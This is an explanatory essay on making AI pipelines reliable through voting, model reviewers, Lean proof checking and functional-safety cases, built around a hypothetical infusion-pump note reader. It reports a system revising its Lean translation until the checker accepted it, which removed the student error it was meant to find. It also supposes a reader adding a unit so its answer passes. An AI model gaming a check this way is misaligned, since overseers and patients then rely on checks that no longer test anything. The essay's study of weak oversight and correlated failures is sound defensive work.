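With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The table shows how the required lead affects the whole task if every step has the same *p*.

| Lead required | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
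| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about a thousand times less likely, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four votes. The number of calls therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

The method depends on short steps. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves with the same accuracy per move, only 37% of replies would be entirely correct. With 10,000 moves, only about one reply in 22,000 would be. Matching answers could take a very long time to appear, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

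### When voting makes an answer worse

The same formula shows that the method fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, because requiring a larger lead makes the system more likely to choose that answer. If p = 0.4 and the other 60% of replies agree on one wrong answer, a single vote is right 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of three lowers that to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to 1.7%.

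The right answer must be the most likely one at every step, but it doesn't need more than half of the votes. If it gets 40% and two wrong answers get 30% each, requiring a large enough lead will usually select the right one. But if, at just one of the million steps, the right answer had a 40% chance and one wrong answer had the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes would complete the whole task only 23% of the time, even if every other step were always correct.

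An average error rate can't reveal such a step. If a model got one reply in a thousand wrong on average, and all its errors fell on the same thousandth of the steps, it would be certain to get about 1,049 steps of the puzzle wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong in both runs. At one error per thousand steps, each run would contain about ten errors, so the result rules out the worst case, in which both runs fail on the same ten steps. But the test could easily miss a smaller overlap. Independent errors would coincide on only 0.01 steps on average, and even if errors coincided fifty times as often, the most likely number of shared errors would still be zero.

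Errors did overlap on the full task. If they were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. With a high limit on reply length, both were wrong on many more, especially when the software tried to repair malformed replies. Discarding flagged replies reduced the number of these steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

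Structured output calls for caution because a malformed reply can be a sign that the reasoning went wrong. Forcing or repairing the format makes replies easier to process but removes that sign.

### The step that took 18 rounds

One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The smallest disk had just moved, one peg held only disk 13, and another held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies reversed the order of the list of disks, treating disk 14 as the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it.

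The right answer eventually won, and extra samples taken afterwards increased its lead. This was partly luck, because the mistaken replies put disk 13 at different ends of the list and the software counted them as two different answers. If they had all put it at the same end, a single wrong answer would have received all their votes.

The software checked that each reply listed all 20 disks exactly once, but not that the move was legal. An acceptance test with a few more lines of code could have rejected any move onto a smaller disk, which would have eliminated both wrong answers.

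Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that a particular wording doesn't keep causing the same error. This may help when the wording is the cause, but in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment with programs from 12 models, changing the prompt's style did little to make failures more independent.

### What MAKER's result depends on

The prompt supplied the solution method, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues did this to study how reliably a model follows a plan separately from how well it makes one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. Under the working rule for the infusion system, every step belongs in ordinary code. The result is useful as a test of voting but less informative about tasks for which builders need a model.

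They also tried a more general version on multiplication, in which model calls propose ways to split a problem, vote on the proposals, solve the parts and vote on the results. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% for two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. These experiments were preliminary, and the votes were easy to count because the answers were exact. But two summaries of a medical history may be equally good without sharing a sentence, so software would need another model to decide whether they match, and that model can also make mistakes.

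MAKER nevertheless shows that faults can be contained even when every step uses the same model. A vote can stop an error at the step where it occurs if mistakes are occasional, steps are short and messages are complete.

### Models that judge other models

A reviewer may have an advantage over a vote because it can examine the reasoning behind an answer, but a model reviewer may accept the same mistakes as the model it reviews. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give higher marks to similar models.

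Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity between models that doesn't reward accuracy itself. An older measure does this by accounting for how often two models would both be right or both be wrong by chance. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will have the same result on 82%. If they actually have the same result on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to every option.

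Nine models then judged other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. The remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges. Stopping a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough, because a similar model may have much the same bias.

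Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend on the leaderboards discussed earlier. If this trend continues, the mistakes left in the best models will be the ones other good models are least likely to detect.

The study is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. It measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and its models date from around 2024. Its judges had only their own knowledge to rely on, and a reviewer that can run a test or consult the source has a better chance of catching errors. Similarly, the inspector in Bu and colleagues' pipeline helped only when it could see the original problem.

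### Copies of one model working together

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes experiments from August 2026 that show how alike copies of one model can be. In one, 30 agents with the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents that were free to write any short story chose the same title in several runs. Anthropic concludes that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too.

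Discussion doesn't necessarily correct this. In another experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had some facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better.

Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The shared facts had pushed most agents towards the same wrong answer, and the vote confirmed it, as in the formula when *p* is below a half. In MAKER, at least, each call produced its vote without access to the other calls' answers.

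These agents failed partly because the deciding facts were spread among them. The comparison with a single agent suggests that dividing the evidence for one decision between several calls is risky.

Some reviews did catch errors during a much larger project, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and they found several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (an intermediate theorem), but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms.

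On the afternoon of the same day, an agent tried to cancel a function from the wrong side of an equation, then noticed the error and corrected it. That evening, an agent made the same kind of error while reviewing another lemma and had to withdraw its approval after a colleague objected. The model apparently tends to make this mistake, but not on every attempt, so a second look by the same model can catch it.

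Anthropic selected these excerpts because they were interesting, with Claude doing most of the selection, so they can't show how many errors the reviews missed. In the August experiments' vulnerability search, 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The Mythos Preview team found 266 software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false findings the reviews removed.

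### Measuring what a reviewer adds

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, takes the covariance formula that Littlewood and Miller used for two development methods and applies it to reviews. The two programs are replaced by a producer that may make a mistake and a checker that may miss it. If the same inputs tend to mislead both, more mistakes escape than you would expect from their average error rates. Hiring a different company to do the checking doesn't help much if it uses the same model as the producer.

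A builder can estimate the effect by comparing two miss rates. Ghanem divides the checker's miss rate on the producer's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted mistakes. A ratio of 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio suggests that the checker shares the producer's weaknesses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the infusion system's note reader gets 30 weights wrong in 1,000 notes. A second model checks each weight against the note. It misses 10 of 100 mistakes that people planted in other notes, but 15 of the reader's own 30. The ratio of the two miss rates is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Based on the planted mistakes, the builder would have expected 3 wrong weights to reach the pump, but 15 do. The planted mistakes have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the ratio will mostly measure how obvious the planted ones are.

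A human checker isn't necessarily independent either. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the model's verdict before forming a view may be influenced by it. Ghanem also hypothesizes, more broadly, that models which write, defend and attack software will share failures across all three jobs, but nobody has tested this directly yet.

### A proof checker between agents

A program that checks mathematical proofs avoids most of these difficulties. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that computers can check, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how the author found the proof or how convincing it looks.

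In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running one Claude model worked for 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

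The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Prove2Me*, 2026) designed around separating each theorem's statement from its proof.

An agent publishes a statement, which nobody can change afterwards. Any agent can then submit a proof of it. The platform checks that the proof proves exactly that statement, has no gaps and adds no new assumptions. A proof may use other published statements, including ones not yet proved. Agents can therefore divide up a large theorem, with one showing that it follows from several smaller ones and others proving those.

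A lemma's statement is an interface in Parnas's sense, and it hides the proof. An agent can use a lemma without knowing how another agent proved it, and a different proof can replace the first without affecting anything else. If a proof contains a mistake, Lean rejects it, so the error doesn't spread. MAKER needs the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, whereas here a model could fail a thousand times and still need only one correct proof.

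Checking each piece separately leaves gaps. If one agent proved A using B and another proved B using A, both proofs would pass even though neither statement had been established. After the run, the team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single Lean project. According to Anthropic, this build fails if the final theorem depends on anything except Lean's three standard axioms.

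Every proof depends on the kernel, so a fault in it could cause checking to fail for all of them. The team therefore also ran the whole proof through nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, and nanoda accepted it. N-version programming is especially practical here because the checker is much smaller than the work it checks.

The rest of the Lean software is larger and has more room for faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For certain inputs, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the whole text. The security company could use both results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

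The kernel was not at fault. The false proof used a feature that trusts the results of compiled code, and Lean lists this trust as an additional axiom. Anthropic's requirement that proofs use only the three standard axioms would have excluded the proof. The Lean developers completed the fix five days after the report. More generally, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel guarantees one step of a longer process, and people have to validate what comes before and after it by other means.

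### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The statement to be proved is the most important thing that comes before the kernel. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. If someone mistakenly defined a prime number as a positive whole number with no divisors, nothing would satisfy the definition, because every positive whole number is divisible by 1. Lean would then accept a proof that every prime is greater than a million, because there would be no primes to serve as counterexamples.

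*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. A formal version that doesn't require the set to contain any points is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another faulty version says only that for each point, some point has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because the point itself qualifies. Lean will never accept a proof of the false version, but it will accept a proof of the trivial one, which other people may then cite as the real theorem.

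Such mistakes are common when models translate mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that could use tools to check its work. Lean accepted 87.2% of its statements as well formed, but only 57.7% met the researchers' standard for preserving the original meaning. Chen and colleagues cite another audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful.

Repeating a step until the checker accepts it can cause this kind of mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to find their errors. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, and Lean couldn't process the step as written. The system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the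 mistake it was supposed to find. This happened even though the model's instructions were to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

The infusion system could fail in the same way. If Quantities rejects "154" and the control software reports the missing unit to the reader, the model may add "kg" so that its answer passes. The separate check prevents this by confirming that the reader's words occur in the note.

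### Where a wrong statement matters

The Fermat proof had the advantage of a short final statement that uses only elementary terms. People wrote the statement, and a separate tool confirmed that it matched a reference version. The build also derives the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, from this statement.

Mistakes in the thousands of intermediate statements couldn't make the final theorem false. Lean won't accept a proof of a false lemma, so a false lemma mainly wastes the agents' time. If a lemma is true but weaker than its author intended, a proof that uses it either works with the weaker version or fails. The agents' reviews of one another's statements therefore saved effort, but the correctness of the result depended on Lean.

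Anyone who reuses an intermediate theorem elsewhere has less protection. The project proved only restricted versions of several famous theorems, which were enough for this proof, and its documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. Most projects also need new definitions to state their goal, and a mistake in one can change the final result.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by having people review a small core of each project: its goal, the definitions it depends on and the main intermediate theorems. Agents can add other lemmas without review. To help people who don't read Lean, a separate agent translates each core statement back into ordinary mathematics. This agent is given the Lean code and its definitions but not the original source, so it can't copy the intended meaning from the source. A person then compares the translation with the source.

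In one example, the translation showed that a statement included the case n = 0 and didn't require two sets of numbers to be related. A reader who already knew the intended theorem might easily have overlooked both points.

The infusion system could use the same method for the part that ordinary code can't verify. A builder could prove that the dosing rule always calculates the ordered rate from the weight it receives, but the proof would still hold if that weight were out of date. Before the pump starts, ordinary code could therefore turn the values in use into a sentence, such as "5 µg/kg/min for a patient weighing 162 lb". A nurse who has first read the note could then see that it gives today's weight as 154 lb.

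## Working out what the whole arrangement guarantees

The infusion system now has a conversion routine that rejects values without units, a check that the reader's words occur in the note, perhaps a second reader, and a nurse who sees the values before the pump starts. The hospital can't work out how often a patient will get a dangerous dose by testing each part separately. To do that, safety engineers write a *safety case*, a single argument with supporting evidence, in which they start from the possible harm and show how each part helps prevent it.

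### From a hazard to a set of claims

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes risk as what can go wrong, how likely it is and how severe the outcome would be. Engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, and the risk reduction they need determines the safety integrity level (SIL). They then break each requirement down into claims about individual parts. In a process plant, for example, they break down the requirement that the software must shut down a reactor at high pressure into claims about a particular pressure sensor, controller, network and valve.

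For the wind turbine in the earlier examples, the hazard is the rotor turning faster than 20 rpm. The argument for the turbine's overspeed protection might look like this.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensors | At least one of the two reports the true speed | Failure records and regular calibration |
| Protection logic | It triggers the brake by 18 rpm | Code review and tests |
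| Brake | It acts within four seconds | Timed tests |
| Partitioning | The screen software can't change the limit or delay the logic | Tests of memory protection and measurements of the longest delay |
| Independence | The two sensors rarely fail together | Different measuring principles, separate cables, failure records |

To put a number on the whole, engineers consider every fault that could lead to the hazard and add up

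how often the fault occurs × the chance that every protection misses it when it does

The second factor is easy to get wrong, because a checker's average miss rate understates how often it misses faults that come from a weakness it shares with the component it checks.

### The beta factor

Suppose each of the turbine's two sensors fails to report one overspeed in 1,000, and a share β of these failures, the beta factor, strikes both sensors at once. With *p* for the probability that one sensor fails, the chance that both fail is roughly

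βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is zero, both sensors fail together once in a million overspeeds. If β is 5%, the first term gives 50 in a million and the second adds about 1. A third sensor would remove almost all of the second term and leave the first unchanged. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the sensors were independent.

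Engineers seldom see enough joint failures to measure β directly, so IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating it. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) describes the checklist as 37 questions about eight kinds of defence. Engineers score each answer, and the total determines β. For hardware, the result is usually a few per cent.

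Builders can't use these figures for model errors, because IEC limits Annex D of Part 6, which contains the checklist, to common causes related to hardware. IEC's 2025 draft of the next edition adds methods for circuit boards and complex chips but keeps this limit. Two model calls could run in different countries on separate power supplies, score very well on the checklist, and still misread the same phrase because they use the same weights.

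A builder has to measure the overlap in errors instead. In the invented test of two note readers, reader A was wrong on 30 of 1,000 notes, and reader B was also wrong on 18 of those 30, or 60%.

Showing that the overlap is small takes a lot of data. If reader B had been right on all 30 of those notes, the builder could say with 95% confidence only that the true overlap was below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 errors with no overlap, which means about 10,000 notes at this error rate, or 300,000 for a reader that is wrong only once in 1,000 notes.

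### Three illustrations

In each example below, a stage is wrong on 5% of inputs. The table gives the share of inputs for which the system outputs a wrong answer.

| Illustration | Errors independent | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four stages in series | 18.5% | 5% |
| 2. One stage and a checker | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 3. Majority vote of three versions | 0.73% | About 1.9% |

**Illustration 1.** Four stages run in series, and each is right on 95% of inputs. A mistake in any stage makes the final answer wrong, so the error permeability of everything after that stage is 1. If the mistakes are independent, the chain is right on 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of inputs. If all four stages are wrong on the same 5% of inputs, the chain is right on 95%. If no two stages are ever wrong on the same input, the chain is right on 80%, which is the worst case.

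Correlation therefore doesn't harm a chain by itself. Using a different supplier's model for each stage could even make the chain less accurate, if the new models are wrong just as often but on different inputs. Correlation can do harm if the builder expects later stages to notice earlier mistakes, because those stages then also act as checkers.

**Illustration 2.** A stage makes errors on 5% of inputs, and its checker catches 90% of the errors in a test set. If the checker also catches 90% of the stage's errors, 5% × 0.1 = 0.5% of inputs produce an undetected error. Now suppose it cannot detect half of the stage's errors and catches 90% of the rest. The first half adds 2.5% and the second 0.25%, so 2.75% of inputs produce an undetected error. The checker then catches only 45% of the stage's errors, although it caught 90% of those in the test set.

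A second checker with the same blind spot would help very little. Even if its other misses were independent of the first checker's, undetected errors would fall only from 2.75% to about 2.53%. Halving the stage's own error rate would cut them to about 1.4%, and removing the blind spot would cut them to 0.5%.

**Illustration 3.** Three versions, each wrong on 5% of inputs, vote on the answer. The majority is wrong when at least two versions are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.73% of inputs. If β is 30%, all three versions fail together on 1.5% of inputs. Each also fails separately on 3.5%, which makes the majority wrong on another 0.36%, for a total of about 1.9%. Using five versions would reduce the total to about 1.5%, and adding more would not take it below 1.5%.

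This calculation assumes that a common cause affects all three versions. Some causes affect only two, which is enough to make the majority vote fail, so the builder should count every input on which at least two versions fail.

Assuming that components fail independently makes a chain look less reliable than it is, but makes checks and votes look more reliable than they are. Checks and votes depend on one component being right when another is wrong, and shared bias makes that less likely. Given Eckhardt and Lee's result, some errors are likely to overlap even between components that have nothing in common, so wherever the safety case multiplies two error rates, it needs a measured figure for how often both components fail together.

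### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

In industries that follow IEC 61508, a builder who puts a model into such an arrangement also has to satisfy an assessor. Part 3 of the 2010 edition includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the table marks AI as not recommended at SIL 2 or above. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the table makes no recommendation for or against it. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it to the assessor.

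Lundteigen reads the edition more strictly, as not permitting AI at all. Taken literally, though, the row covers only AI that corrects faults. Part 7 of the standard even describes this use favourably, in a passage that *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes. Part 7's reason is that developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That reasoning fits a program built from written rules much better than a language model.

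The strict reading still makes sense in practice. Software at the higher levels has to be predictable, understandable, testable and free from design faults, and Lundteigen explains why each of these is hard to achieve with a trained model. For example, training data takes the place of an explicit specification, and nobody can review a model's behaviour line by line.

Engineers once had similar doubts about software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electrical relays, and many engineers objected that software was harder to understand and could hide faults for years. Industry then developed rules for software, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Lundteigen's account of this history suggests that the rules for AI could change too. One difference is that engineers could read the programs they distrusted, which is harder to do with AI models.

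### What TR 5469 recommends

The most detailed general guidance is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which is still current. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of good practice.

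TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role in the system.

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but only in a supporting role such as diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Used only while people develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of separation and control |

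It also divides technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models usually fall into class II or III. At level D, developers can apply the existing standards whatever the class, because the safety function doesn't depend on the AI.

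*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how developers use level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, which helps operators understand the situation, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. A wrong prediction could mislead an operator, but it can't stop the shutdown system from working.

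For AI that does more than advise, TR 5469 describes three ways to build protection around it:

- A conventional backup, such as a simpler controller or switching off the power, takes over when a monitor detects a problem.
- A conventional supervisor keeps the AI's output within safe limits.
- Several AI components do the same job, and the system votes on or combines their outputs.

The first is close to Simplex. The monitor may use AI, but developers then have to consider how independent it is of the component it monitors. The second has the same drawback as the range check on the pump's rate. Wide limits let some overdoses through, but limits tight enough to stop them all would practically determine the rate and make the model unnecessary.

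The guidance on the third is too optimistic in describing separately trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. The experiments with separately written programs and with pairs of language models give good reason to doubt this. Elsewhere, TR 5469 recommends different training data, teams and types of AI, and suggests that developers use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. This advice is better, but a simulation can reveal only the shared failures that its test cases trigger.

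*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* proposes treating an AI component's errors like random hardware failures and allowing them part of the system's failure budget. This can work for a single component if the test inputs resemble the ones it receives in use. It is risky for redundant components, which may fail on the same inputs. Ladkin notes that statistical methods for evaluating safety software remain controversial.

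Ladkin's main criticism is that TR 5469 assumes conventional software queries a trained model and uses its output. NASA's experimental F-15 flight controller didn't fit this structure, because a neural network's output changed the commands to the aircraft's controls. The paper doesn't consider language models, but the redesigned infusion system fits the assumed structure well, since ordinary code calls the note reader and processes what it returns.

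The note reader's level depends on what surrounds it. (A real pump would come under medical-device standards, but the levels are still a useful guide.) If nothing else would stop a wrong rate, the reader is part of the safety function and belongs in level A1. If conventional code independently blocks dangerous rates, the reader belongs in level C, because its mistakes still affect how often that code has to act. Even at level C, a class III model has no accepted set of methods. Only level D allows a model that keeps learning during use. A supplier that replaces a hosted model without notice creates much the same problem, so the builder should insist on a fixed version.

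### Standards still in preparation

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 covers conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of it on 11 April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 may depend on the TS 22440 series. In a draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, the standard on its own covers class I software, but it covers class II software only in combination with the requirements of TS 22440. If the final text keeps this wording and the series isn't ready, developers of class II systems will have to wait for some of their rules.

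ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars, doesn't mention AI and so doesn't explicitly prohibit it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* therefore describes it as the only safety standard known to its authors that allows AI. In December 2024, ISO published a supplement for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It includes guidance on building a safety argument for the AI system, but as a publicly available specification it has less standing than a full international standard.

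### The argument for the infusion system

The argument for the infusion system also has to begin with a hazard, which the hospital might define as a dose more than 10% above or below the one ordered. Losing the unit of weight would then cause a hazard, because it more than doubles the dose. Using last visit's 162 lb instead of today's 154 lb would be a mistake but not a hazard, because it raises the dose by only 5%.

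The next table assumes that the tests suggested in earlier sections went as hoped, and uses the invented results for the two readers.

| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| No weight without a unit reaches the dosing rule | The conversion routine has no default unit and rejected all 200 injected cases | Yes |
| The dosing rule calculates the right rate from its inputs | The code is short enough to review completely | Yes |
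| One patient's note can't affect another's order | Each call has a new context, and an invented word in one note never reached another call | Yes, for the channels searched |
| The reader returns the right weight | It was wrong on 30 of 1,000 notes | Only as an error rate for similar notes |
| A second reader catches the first one's mistakes | Both gave the same wrong weight on 15 of those 30 notes | Only for half of them |
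| The reader returns the right dose and concentration | Nobody has tested this | No |

The well-supported claims concern ordinary code and isolation. The weaker ones concern how well models read and how well they catch each other's mistakes.

To compare possible improvements, suppose 8 of reader A's 30 wrong weights are off by more than 10%. Five of these are in notes that record two weights, and the second reader repeats three of them. Suppose also that the ward weighs each patient and gets the weight wrong once in 1,000 times. Ordinary code can compare the ward's weight with the weight read from the note and send the order to a person if they differ by more than 10%.

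| Arrangement | Dangerous weights per million orders |
|---|---|
| One reader | 8,000 |
| Two readers that must agree | 3,000 |
| One reader that returns every weight with its date | 3,000 at best |
| One reader, compared with a weight that staff type into the record | 170 |
| One reader, compared with a weight sent directly by the scale | 8 |

The comparison with the scale helps by far the most. It replaces the claim that two models rarely make the same mistake, which the evidence contradicts, with the claim that a model and a scale rarely do. The last figure is 8,000 ÷ 1,000, on the assumption that the model and the scale fail independently. It is slightly pessimistic, because a wrong reading from the scale would go unnoticed only if it came close to the reader's wrong weight.

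The row above it shows how a shared cause can return if staff copy the weight from the note in 2% of cases instead of weighing the patient. Both weights then come from the note, so comparing them can't catch a mistake in it. These cases account for about 160 of the 170 dangerous weights. Connecting the scale directly to the system eliminates these cases.

Using the scale's weight alone would be simpler, but it could leave up to 1,000 dangerous weights per million, because nothing would check the scale. Returning every dated weight is still worthwhile, since it could prevent most of the smaller mistakes with little extra work. All the figures are rough, and the first one could easily be half or twice as large because it comes from only eight errors. Lundteigen describes how plants record failures during operation and use those records to recalculate reliability. The hospital should do the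 same, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

The scale doesn't help with the rest of the order. A barcode on the bag could similarly confirm the solution's concentration. The dose is harder to confirm because it may appear only in the note. A dose limit for each drug would catch 50 µg/kg/min in place of 5, but probably not 8 in place of 5. For smaller errors like this, the argument still depends on the reader's untested accuracy and on a nurse reading the note carefully.

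IEC 61508 ranks safer design above protective devices, and protective devices above information for users. Comparing the weights is a protective device, and the sentence shown to the nurse is information. A safer design would be an order form with separate fields for the dose and its unit, so there would be no free text for a model to misread.
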